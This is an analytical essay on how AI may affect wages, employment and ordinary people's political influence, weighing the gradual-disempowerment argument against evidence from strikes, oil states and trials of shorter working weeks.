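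New jobs have replaced old ones in the past. Esposito and Zhang cite research by the economist David Autor and colleagues, who estimate that about 60% of Americans in 2018, and 74% of professionals, worked under job titles that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence against the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to do, but weaker evidence about transformative AI, because the new jobs required abilities that machines lacked. Korinek and Suh point out that new occupations mostly recombine old abilities. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what she wants, writes instructions, reads the result and tries again. An AI that could do each of these steps could do the new job as soon as the job appeared.

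People may also prefer some work to be done by a human even when a machine could do it just as well. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. A small amount of this work might be enough to support pay. In their model, labour stays scarce as long as the share of tasks that machines do is below K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. If there were 99 times as much capital as labour, only slightly more than 1% of tasks would need to be reserved for people.

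This works only if people refuse substitutes for human service. If they will pay almost any price for a human judge, judges' pay can rise with output. But if they regard human service as a pleasant extra, the work is what Restrepo calls supplementary, and the cost of the machine version limits its pay. Restrepo expects that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would turn down a superhuman team of therapists. Tastes may differ between services. Parents would probably accept a machine's diagnosis if it saved their child, while concert audiences might care a good deal about who is playing. Like demand for human attention in general, this demand could support people's pay without filling a 40-hour week.

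In Esposito and Zhang's model, human work survives for a different reason. People have to spend some time reviewing and correcting each task AI does, so every increase in output requires some human hours. This describes much of today's office work well, but the need for review may not last. At the software company in He and colleagues' study, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes once agents became common.

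### The falling American labour share

Workers' share of output in American nonfarm businesses fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. For a given level of productivity, that fall makes hourly pay 17% lower, equivalent to losing between eight and nine years of growth at the long-run rate.

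Pay is still rising, but more slowly than productivity. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1% and hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. If working hours fell as pay rose at the historical rate, that pay rise would shorten a 40-hour week by about four minutes, compared with almost eight if pay had kept up with productivity.

A broader measure has also fallen. In the same quarter, workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

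ITIF, an American technology think tank, calls the alarm over these figures a false panic. It points out that national income includes the rent homeowners would receive if they let out their own homes. Rental income rose by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, which ITIF blames on a housing shortage, while wages and salaries rose by 68%. This is a good reason to be careful with the 49.6% figure, but it can't explain the fall in the Bureau's business measure, which leaves out owner-occupied homes.

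It is uncertain how much AI has contributed to the fall in workers' share of income. Economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) think it has been a leading cause since the pandemic, partly because companies are spending heavily on data centres and partly because AI lets them put off hiring. But the share was falling long before chatbots existed, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the long-run causes. The recent figures are consistent with AI starting to shift income from workers to owners, but they would look much the same if the older causes had simply continued.

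### Jobs lost before jobs created

Employment data don't yet show a large loss of jobs. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries. Between late 2022 and the first quarter of 2026, workplaces that already existed lost jobs equal to 14.7% of 2019 employment in industries more exposed to AI language models and 12.5% in less exposed ones. The difference is well within the range of chance, and new workplaces more than made up for the losses overall.

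The signs of change are clearer among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whom Esposito and Zhang cite, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations. By August 2026, a tracker run by the data company Revelio Labs showed a gap of 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages. If employers mainly respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, total employment will change slowly at first, and the people affected will have little savings or capital.

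Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses naturally appear before job creation. A company can immediately use AI to do its existing work in fewer hours, but finding customers for additional output takes time, and new companies take even longer to grow. In the computing era, existing American firms lost jobs on balance, yet by 1998 firms started since 1978 employed 42% of workers. Other studies they cite find that AI has already raised the number of new businesses by 10–20% in the industries where it helps founders most. Those businesses tend to be small, and many founders may never hire anyone.

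The size of the temporary loss depends heavily on how fast AI arrives. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden 50% improvement in the efficiency of computing immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6% and real pay by 9.2%, and hours take about three years to recover. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about a quarter of a percent. A dip that small would not show up in today's payroll data, so we can't tell from the lack of visible job losses whether AI is slowly replacing workers or having no effect on employment. The simulation covers only one limited improvement, with people still checking the work, so it offers little reassurance about an economy in which AI keeps improving and its work no longer needs checking.

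## Whether working less would cost people their influence

If AI did most of the work, most people would depend on owners or governments for their income, and would need some way to make those owners or governments pay. Today employers need staff and governments need taxpayers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. A woman who chooses to work 20 hours a week because she can afford to keeps that influence, but she may lose it if she works 20 hours because no employer wants more of her time.

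### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no human or machine seizes power. Applied to work, the argument has four steps.

1. States and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. They need people's labour, the taxes on that labour, and enough consent for officials, soldiers and voters to cooperate.
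2. AI that does the same work better or more cheaply reduces this dependence.
3. States and companies that depend less on people have less reason to serve them, and those that keep spending money on people may fall behind competitors that don't.
4. People's influence therefore shrinks a little at a time, through decisions that each look sensible to whoever makes them.

School funding shows how this could happen. Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $15,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime pay by $100,000. If the government taxes pay at 30%, it gets $30,000 back, so it has a financial reason to fund the school even if it doesn't care about children. If AI does the jobs the pupil would have done, the government gets nothing back, and the school stays open only if voters want it and can make the government fund it.

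None of these steps requires AI to disobey anyone. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us".

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) similarly argue that powerful organisations have two incentives to look after people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. They compare a future AI economy to states that live on oil or minerals, which often do little for their citizens because the money comes from those resources instead. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil eventually runs out and needs workers to extract it.

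Few would deny that states and companies serve people partly because they need their labor. The dispute is over how much that need matters compared with votes, law and ownership. If those matter more, people could lose their jobs and still keep most of their influence.

### Two people who each work 20 hours

Suppose Maya and Leo each work 20 hours a week, produce goods worth $1,500 a week and earn $1,000. Maya used to work 40 hours for the same weekly pay, and she halved her hours when her productivity doubled. No machine can do her job. Leo's employer cut his hours when a machine took over half his tasks, and the machine could now do the rest for $600 a week. The table shows what happens if either of them refuses to work for a week.

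| | Maya refuses | Leo refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the worker loses | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Output the employer loses | $1,500 | None |
| Pay the employer saves | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of using the machine instead | None | $600 |
| Overall effect on the employer | Loses $500 | Gains $400 |

Maya's employer has a reason to listen when she asks for a raise. Leo's employer would be better off without him, so Leo keeps his job only as long as a contract, a law or his employer's goodwill protects him.

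Halving her week did not weaken Maya's position, because a week's absence would cost her employer $500, the same as when she worked 40 hours. If she had cut her week only to 30 hours, at her new hourly pay, she would produce $2,250 and earn $1,500, so her absence would cost $750. She would then have more free time and more bargaining power than before.

In practice, an employer can often replace Maya, and then it loses only the cost of hiring and training her replacement. Workers therefore do better when they refuse to work as a group. If 100 workers like Maya strike, the firm loses $50,000 a week, but if 100 workers like Leo strike, it saves $40,000 a week. Shorter weeks could help or hurt a strike. Firms need more people to do the same work, so fewer unemployed people are left to replace strikers, but colleagues who keep working have more spare hours to cover for them.

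Leo's bargaining power also disappeared before his job did. When the machine cost $1,500 a week, replacing him would have cost his employer $500, just as losing Maya would. When the machine cost $1,200, replacing him would have cost $200, and at $1,000 it would have cost nothing. His hours, output and pay could have stayed the same throughout. The Danish records that show no effect of chatbots on hours or pay are therefore weak evidence that workers' bargaining power has not fallen.

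### What people have won by refusing

English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses both revolts to show that people resist disruptive technology, though he grants that the direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better when they struck in 2023, partly over AI, and won some limits on its use. Leo's position is closer to that of the machine-breakers, because the studios still needed writers.

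Strikes have also won political rights, but not reliably. Belgian socialists called three general strikes for the vote. According to Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database, 15,000 miners near Mons had stopped work within two days of the call in April 1893, and 65 factories in Verviers had closed. Parliament gave adult men the vote that month, but gave some of them extra votes for property or education.

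The 1902 strike for equal votes failed. *1902: Belgian General Strike* recounts that the civil guard fired into a crowd, killing six people and injuring fourteen, and that the party's council called off the strike to avoid more bloodshed. A peaceful two-week strike in 1913 won only a commission of inquiry. *Belgian socialists general strike for universal suffrage, 1913*, the database's entry on that strike, gives it nine points out of ten, which seems generous because equal suffrage for men came only in 1919, after the First World War. Belgian industry presumably needed its miners as much in 1902 as in 1893, so employers' need for labour can't explain why the 1893 strike succeeded and the 1902 strike failed.

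A comparison across many countries gives more support to the link between labour and democracy. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) records which social groups dominated each major mass movement against a regime between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow when industrial workers led the protests. The evidence for the urban middle classes was weaker, and peasant revolts rarely led to democratic reform.

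The result for peasants matters here because every country depended on the food they grew. Dahlum and colleagues suggest that industrial workers succeeded because they could coordinate through unions, social democratic parties and labour networks abroad. Plantation owners also depended heavily on enslaved people's work, but enslaved people had almost no influence because their owners punished any refusal with violence. People whose work is needed gain influence from it only if they can withhold it, and usually only if they can do so together.

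Rulers also gave people the vote because they feared revolution. Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the world, unite!* uses revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened European governments felt between 1820 and 1938. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a summary on Democratic Audit, reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries. For a country with a 5% chance of reform in a given year, that would mean a chance of a little over 8%. The working-paper version found little support for the rival theory that countries become democratic simply as they modernise.

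People don't need a job to join a revolution, so this evidence weakens the claim that influence comes from labour. But a revolution's chances depend on whether soldiers will fire on the crowd. A government with autonomous drones would need fewer soldiers, and the drones would not refuse an order out of sympathy. Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, notes that new weapons have repeatedly shifted power between states and their citizens. Needing fewer soldiers could also reduce the influence people gain from military service. Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that war led to wider suffrage, perhaps because governments needed men to fight. Labour, military service and the threat of revolt are separate sources of influence, but AI could weaken all three at once.

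### When votes outlast the need for labour

Once people have the vote, they can use it without going on strike. *Democratization and the Size of Government*, another paper by Aidt, finds that wider voting rights went with higher public spending per head in Western Europe between 1820 and 1913, although the pattern varied a lot between countries. Pensioners are the clearest modern case. Employers no longer need most of them, and they can't strike, but politicians in most rich democracies are wary of cutting their pensions.

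This is good evidence that people can keep their influence after they stop being useful. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, relies on the same point when it argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But pensioners are a minority in countries where governments still need most other adults, and those adults expect to draw pensions themselves one day. No country has yet tested whether votes would protect people if hardly anyone worked.

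### What oil states show

States that live on oil or minerals come closest to such a test, because their governments can raise money without taxing most people's work. Their records vary widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

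Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the ruler. Where a revolt was a serious danger, as in Oman, the ruler bought support with public services. Rulers with resource income therefore don't inevitably neglect their citizens, even without democracy. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks this when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

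Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. The government could return to repression once the danger had passed, and better surveillance and cheap drones would make an uprising easier to detect and defeat. Their point about technology seems stronger than their point about renewed repression, since Oman's improvement lasted for decades.

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. If AI profits work the same way, countries that are strong democracies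 when the money arrives have a good chance of staying democratic.

But Norway tests only part of the disempowerment argument. Most working-age Norwegian adults have jobs, and about 70% of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. If Norwegians went on strike or stopped paying income tax, their government would notice immediately. Norway shows that voters can keep control of very large oil revenues while the country needs their work, so it is closer to Maya's case than to Leo's.

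AI profits may also be harder to tax than oil profits. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) concludes from Norway that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into public wealth, but warns that AI profits are likely to move easily between countries. An oil company has to drill where the oil is, while an AI company can often choose where to put its data centres and report its earnings. Countries that only buy AI services from abroad would have even less to tax.

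Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so rich countries were still far from depending on companies as much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, which provides about 75% of its revenue.

### Whether consumers can threaten anyone

Companies need customers as well as workers, so people without jobs might still have influence through what they buy. Drago and Laine describe today's markets as serving people in both roles, since people both produce and buy most of what the economy makes. A shopper can buy elsewhere, and a boycott can hurt a company that ignores its customers.

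Spending gives people influence only if they have money that doesn't depend on the companies they want to influence. Suppose the government taxes a company $100 and gives the money to people who spend all of it on the company's products, which cost $60 to make. The company gets its $100 back but must supply the goods, so it ends up $60 worse off than without the tax. Its owners have no commercial reason to support the payment. A company might want the government to tax other firms to support its customers, but business owners as a group would be giving goods away.

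People with savings or shares are in a stronger position, because they can choose what to buy without asking anyone for the money. Their influence comes from what they own, and they use it by spending. People who live on transfers would still affect what companies make, because firms would compete for their business. They could punish a firm for bad service by boycotting it, but a boycott couldn't stop a government from cutting their payments.

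Consumers may also have less control over their own choices if AI produces most of what they read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-generated content to change culture and possibly to exploit people's weaknesses. The worry is reasonable because companies already spend heavily on shaping what people want, though nobody knows how much AI could increase that influence.

### Whether recipients can defend their payments

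In the earlier example of 100 households in which five own all the machines, the other 95 have almost all the votes. *What is Work For?* (2026) summarises the standard prediction in political science that workers who lose out to technology will demand more public spending and support parties that redistribute income. The disempowerment argument holds in a democracy only if something stops a large majority from getting what it votes for.

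Concentrated wealth could reduce people's influence. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased the technology industry's interest in bending regulation in its own favour, known as regulatory capture. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn that inequality caused by AI threatens democracy through the influence of the rich and through public discontent.

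Competition between countries could also limit what voters get. Drago and Laine expect that if a country taxes AI companies to fund a basic income, it will fall behind countries that don't. Duvenaud predicts that every politician will promise to protect people's jobs but none will be able to, because slowing automation alone would put any country at too great a disadvantage. He points out that the countries that built nuclear weapons never held a referendum on whether to build them.

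The strength of this pressure would depend on how much the payments cost. In the example, machines produce 950 per household, so giving every household its old income of 100 would take just over a tenth of their output. The owners reinvest 56% of that output and consume the rest, so a tax on their consumption could cover the payments without reducing investment. A country could support everyone at the old standard and still grow as fast as its rivals. The owners could make the tax harder to collect by threatening to leave, but the machines' output would still be large enough to fund the payments.

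Duvenaud also worries about conflict among recipients. When people earn their own living, one person's success usually doesn't hurt others. But if everyone lives on a fixed pot of public money, each person gains when someone else gets less, and the government has to decide whose way of life deserves support. Duvenaud concedes that recipients could still work together to make the pot bigger. An equal payment to everyone would give them a shared interest in doing so, while having officials judge each claim would set them against each other.

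He expects people with free time to become activists, and governments to respond by restricting protest. He argues that a democracy can tolerate some road-blocking when most people have to be at work, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of them are free all day. Governments would also have less reason to let people move and act freely, because the economy would no longer rely on them getting to work.

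Wiblin pointed out a tension in Duvenaud's argument that people would lose their influence because they had become too good at using it, and Duvenaud agreed that he meant this. His argument is plausible for a state that can easily suppress protest. In a country with working courts and elections, a large group of people with time to organise might instead win, and early unemployment could produce far more political pressure than his scenario allows.

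### Replies to the argument

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that the evidence points to a few people gaining power rather than everyone losing it. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. He also can't see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if their AI systems did what these leaders wanted. They are few enough to make agreements, and AI could warn them of the danger. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

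This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity would lose control, but it should not much reassure people who live on their wages. Davidson agrees that states will have less reason to put citizens first once their labour has no economic value, and he notes that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to have influence. For most people, it makes little difference whether a few owners or no humans hold power, except that human owners might be easier to persuade.

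Duvenaud argues that owning wealth today doesn't guarantee a share of tomorrow's. The English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new fortunes. He also mentions kings who kept their titles but lost their power, a weaker comparison because Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France lost theirs in violent revolutions rather than gradually. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small share of the output forever. He expects the danger to come after a long and comfortable period, when machines and people start to compete for land or energy.

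In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit answers critics who say that one part of society will keep the others in check, because the state can regulate the economy, culture can influence the state, or people with money can shape culture. He accepts each of these claims but argues that the state, culture and the economy all depend less on people as AI improves, so relying on one to correct another doesn't solve the problem. His argument is most convincing about the state. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or transfers would have no other income if the government stopped protecting those payments.

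Another proposed safeguard is to give everyone an AI representative that follows politics and argues for their interests. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that millions of assistants, each loyal to a different person, may struggle to coordinate, while companies and governments can use AI to act with one purpose. It concludes that people would still need a state committed to their interests. Better advice would also do little for Leo, who may understand his situation perfectly and still have no bargaining power because his employer can do without him.

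Jedlička objects that the argument treats people as passive. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe how a loss of influence feeds on itself but leave out what would slow it down, such as strikes, protest movements and new parties. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers were, and that Europe, China and the United States are likely to take different paths. His point about different countries is strong, since Oman and Equatorial Guinea differed so much despite similar incomes. His point about resistance depends on timing, because a strike by skilled professionals works only while employers still need them.

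Davidson thinks society can deal with most of these problems as they appear, since a gradual process leaves time to study it and AI can help. That would be reasonable if people's influence declined no faster than their hours and pay. Leo's employer could do without him before his hours or pay had changed, and he would have got better terms by bargaining earlier. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* similarly argues that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Voters can wait longer than strikers can, because a vote still counts after the voter has lost their job. But they will find it easier to win lasting legal protections while employers and governments still need their work.

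## Whether policy can turn AI gains into shorter hours

Governments and unions have shortened the working week many times, and politicians, unions and at least one leading AI company now cite AI as a reason to do it again. Past laws gave people more free time, mostly without cutting their monthly pay, but they did not create jobs in proportion to the hours they cut. Such laws can share out work only while employers still want people to do it.

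### How each lever works

Most laws on the working week set a standard number of hours and make employers pay extra beyond it, rather than forbidding long hours. Suppose an employee earns $25 an hour, or $1,000 for 40 hours. If the standard week drops to 32 hours and overtime pays time and a half, the same 40 hours cost her employer $1,100. The employer can save the extra $100 by cutting her week to 32 hours and hiring someone else for the other eight. But it can also offer its next recruit $22.73 an hour. At that wage, 40 hours with overtime cost $1,000 again, so the employer can keep the 40-hour week without paying more.

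A law that shortens the standard workweek can protect weekly pay, but this makes hiring less attractive. If an employee earns $1,000 for 40 hours and must receive the same pay for 32, her hourly pay rises by 25%, from $25 to $31.25. Hiring a second employee at the new rate for the remaining eight hours adds $250, bringing the total to $1,250. Keeping the first employee for 40 hours would cost only $1,100 if the employer could still use her old rate, with time and a half after 32 hours. If the law required the new rate for all her hours, including as the basis for overtime, she would cost $1,375, and splitting the job would be cheaper.

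Paid leave also covers salaried professionals, whom overtime rules often exclude. In the early 2000s, Germans had almost four more weeks of holiday a year than Americans. Giving Americans the same amount would have cut their working year by about 8%, as much as shortening a 40-hour week to just under 37 hours. Lowering the pension age reduces hours worked over a lifetime. Someone who works from 25 to 60 instead of 65 works an eighth fewer years, the same proportional cut as going from 40 hours a week to 35, but somebody has to pay for five more years of pension.

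Other measures let people choose their own hours. Since 2000, Dutch law has let employees ask for shorter or longer hours, and employers need a serious business reason to refuse. In 2018 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall won a contract that lets parents, carers and shift workers take eight extra days off a year instead of a bonus. It also lets many employees cut their week to 28 hours for up to two years, for less pay. Where workers want different hours, such rights suit them better than a single cap, even one set at 37 hours, the best level for Germany in Jarosch and colleagues' model. But these rights don't solve the problem of the two competing neighbours, because Ana still falls behind Ben if only she takes the time off.

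Work-sharing subsidies replace part of the pay people lose when a firm shortens everyone's hours instead of dismissing some of them. Germany's scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, normally covers 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. About 1.5 million people were on it at the peak in 2009, and German employment barely fell that year although output dropped by more than 5%. The scheme works best when the drop in work is temporary. If AI has permanently taken over half of a payroll department's tasks, the subsidy must either end or become a permanent benefit.

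### What past cuts did to jobs, pay and output

Campaigners have often argued that a shorter week creates jobs. If employers need a fixed number of hours, cutting everyone's week from 44 hours to 40 means they need 10% more people. Critics reply that the number of hours isn't fixed. If weekly pay stays the same, each hour of labour costs more, so firms may produce less or buy machines instead of hiring. Economists call the belief in a fixed amount of work the lump-of-labour fallacy.

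Portugal began cutting the workweek from 44 hours to 40 in December 1996. Asai, Lopes and Tondini (2024) found in *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* that affected firms lost both jobs and output. The firms couldn't lower monthly salaries along with hours, so each hour became more expensive and they hired fewer people. An earlier version of the paper found only a small fall in employment, which could have been due to chance, and sales that held steady or rose, partly because of higher prices.

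Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours concluded the opposite in *How a reduction of standard working hours affects employment dynamics* (2010), finding that employment rose because firms eliminated fewer jobs. Firms may well have kept more of their existing staff while hiring fewer new people, in which case the effect on total employment depends on which change was larger. Since some estimates show employment rising and others show it falling, a 10% rise seems very unlikely.

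France cut its standard week from 39 hours to 35, starting in 2000 with firms that had more than 20 employees. By official estimates, the reform created about 350,000 jobs, or 2% of private-sector employment, but the government also cut employers' payroll taxes at the time. Economists who compared large firms with small ones, which had two more years to adapt, found more turnover but no gain in total employment. Another study found that hours fell by less in Alsace-Moselle, where employers could count two extra public holidays towards the cut, than in the rest of France, yet employment there did no worse.

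West German unions negotiated shorter weeks industry by industry from 1985, hoping this would also create jobs. The economist Jennifer Hunt compared industries that made the change at different times. For each hour cut from the standard week, people worked almost an hour less, and hourly pay rose enough to keep monthly pay about level. She found no clear gain in employment.

Higher hourly pay can't be the only reason these cuts created so few jobs. Quebec lowered its standard week from 44 hours to 40 between 1997 and 2000 without asking employers to make up for lost pay. The hours full-time employees worked beyond 40 a week fell by about 20%, but employment still didn't rise. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) compared industries in European countries that shortened their working weeks between 1995 and 2007. It found that hours fell and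 hourly pay rose, but employment didn't increase.

South Korea provides better evidence on output and well-being. It cut its workweek from 44 hours to 40 in stages, starting with the largest firms in 2004. WooRam Park and Yoonsoo Park found that yearly output per worker in manufacturing rose by about 1.5% even though people worked fewer hours. Robert Rudolf used a household survey and found that Koreans became happier with their hours but no more satisfied with their jobs or their lives. He suggested that harder work may have cancelled out the benefit of the time off.

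The laws were disappointing as a way to create jobs, but they did turn productivity gains into leisure. Cutting the week from 44 hours to 40 at the same monthly pay uses up a 10% rise in productivity, or about five years of growth at 2% a year. Employers can afford this if workers go without raises in the meantime, but the cost is harder to absorb when the cut comes all at once.

### Baker's case for sharing the work

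In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, the American economist Baker (2026) argues that even a huge rise in productivity need not cause mass unemployment, because countries can shorten the working year. He starts with 150 million workers averaging 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. He calculates that if AI raised productivity by a third, the same output would take 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker.

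That calculation is wrong, because 180 billion hours would be enough only if productivity rose by half. If it rose by a third, about 203 billion hours would be needed, or 1,350 per worker. Baker's main point still holds, because that is close to the 1,330 hours he gives for German workers today. Americans could take a very large productivity gain as time off and work about as many hours a year as Germans do now.

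But Baker's example requires people to take the whole productivity gain as time off. If they converted gains into time off at the historical rate, a one-third rise in productivity would shorten an 1,800-hour year only to about 1,725 hours. The example also requires hourly pay to rise by the full third, or people would earn less. Baker blames business interests and the politicians they fund for the lack of shorter hours, but many Americans also say in surveys that they want more paid work.

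Baker shows that a country could hold output steady and share the remaining hours, and his argument doesn't require the amount of work to be fixed. His subtitle, "Fewer Hours Mean More Jobs", is a stronger claim, and the evidence from Europe and Quebec doesn't support it as a general rule. But the objection that the amount of work isn't fixed also applies to forecasts that AI will destroy jobs in proportion to the work it takes over. Those forecasts leave out the extra demand and new jobs that cheaper production can create, at least while some tasks still need people.

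In testimony to a US Senate committee, the sociologist Juliet Schor (2025) used history to argue for sharing work. The average working year in rich countries fell from about 3,000 hours in 1870 to 2,000 in 1970, and she says a third fewer jobs had to be replaced as a result. This probably overstates the effect, because people who kept working 3,000 hours would also have earned and spent more, creating more work. Her comparison of how countries have used their productivity growth since 1973 is more useful. She calculates that the United States has used less than 8% of it to reduce hours and Britain 13%, while Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and France have used between 25% and 38%. These countries had access to much the same technology but divided their gains very differently.

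### What the four-day-week trials found

In most four-day-week trials, people work 80% of their previous hours for full pay and try to produce as much as before. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* distinguishes this from part-time work, which reduces pay, and from a compressed week, which fits the same hours into fewer days. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that more than 2.7 million British workers, almost 11% of the workforce, say they work a four-day week, but that figure doesn't measure how many work fewer hours for full pay.

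The largest trial of a four-day week, published by Wen Fan, Schor and two colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025, covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries. According to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*, employers spent about eight weeks reorganising work beforehand, for example by removing unnecessary meetings. Employees answered questions about their well-being two weeks before the change and again after six months.

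In *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, Dolan (2025) reports that the average workweek fell by about five hours, less than a full working day. Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale from 0 to 10, according to The Jerusalem Post. Employees at 12 comparison firms showed no such improvement. People whose hours fell most reported the largest gains, and the benefits were still there a year after the trial began.

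In New Labor Forum's *The Four-Day Workweek*, Schor writes that two survey questions showed no increase in work intensity when people moved from five days to four. Her team was suspicious of this result, so they added more measures and found a very small, inconsistent rise in the pace and amount of work. Many office employers had found time to save. Some restaurants, charities and health-care organisations instead gave people time off without asking them to do more in four days, and benefited because fewer people quit.

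Preparation may explain why these employees felt better while Koreans under a compulsory cut did not. The psychologist Dougal Sutherland, in Science Media Centre's *Global study finds 4-day work week linked to improved wellbeing*, doubts that cutting hours without such coaching would produce the same results. But the firms had also volunteered. The comparison firms had expressed interest but not gone ahead, so they may have had problems that also affected their staff. About 60% of the organisations Schor has studied have 25 or fewer employees, and only a quarter of the employees lack a college degree. Employees who wanted to keep their day off also had a reason to report that the shorter week was going well.

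The study didn't measure companies' output. About 90% of the firms kept the shorter week, so their managers were probably satisfied with it, but few would have volunteered if they had expected it to fail. In an earlier trial of 33 businesses, reported revenue rose by 8% during the trial and was 38% higher than a year before. Inflation and the recovery from the pandemic could explain much of the 38% increase.

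In that earlier trial, 42% of employees said they would need a raise of 26–50% to go back to five days. Going from 32 hours to 40 means working 25% more, so a 25% raise would only keep their hourly pay the same. Another 13% said no amount of money would persuade them, which is stronger evidence of how much they valued the time.

Public-sector trials in Iceland covered a wider range of work, including schools and hospitals. About 2,500 employees went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of such trials, lists improvements in stress and family life. However, the Icelandic report does not mention any adjustment for other differences between these employees and the comparison group.

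The trials are good evidence that some workplaces can give people more free time without waiting for AI. The five hours saved in the largest trial are more than five times the 53 minutes a week that generative AI was saving the average American worker in mid-2026. The trials are much weaker evidence about a law covering every factory, shop and care home, which may have fewer meetings to cancel.

Even employers who get good results may not keep the shorter week. Microsoft's Japanese office reported a 40% rise in productivity during a short trial in 2019 but then went back to five days, according to The Political Quarterly. In *AI will not give you Fridays off*, Schawbel (2026) accepts that shorter weeks can work but expects companies to use the time AI saves to produce more, as he thinks they did with computers and the internet. He quotes Mark Dixon, head of the office-space company IWG, who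 argues that businesses can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours.

Schawbel's argument fits the software company that responded to AI by telling engineers to double their output. It gives good reason to doubt that employers will shorten the week on their own, but less reason to doubt that laws or unions could make them do so. Schor, for example, traces the five-day week from small American garment firms in the 1910s to Ford in 1926, and then to a federal 40-hour standard in 1940, after the Depression had increased support for sharing work.

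### Proposals that cite AI

The most ambitious American proposal is the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano announced on 8 September 2026 that they were reintroducing. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*, Sanders presents the bill as a way for working families to share in the gains from AI. Its endorsers include the United Auto Workers and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

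Sataua (2026), in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*, explains that the bill would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 in stages over about four years. Employers would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after twelve, and they couldn't cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change. David McIntosh, president of the conservative group Club for Growth, argues in Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders' 32-hour workweek plan could make life 'more unaffordable'* that workers could lose jobs and benefits under the plan.

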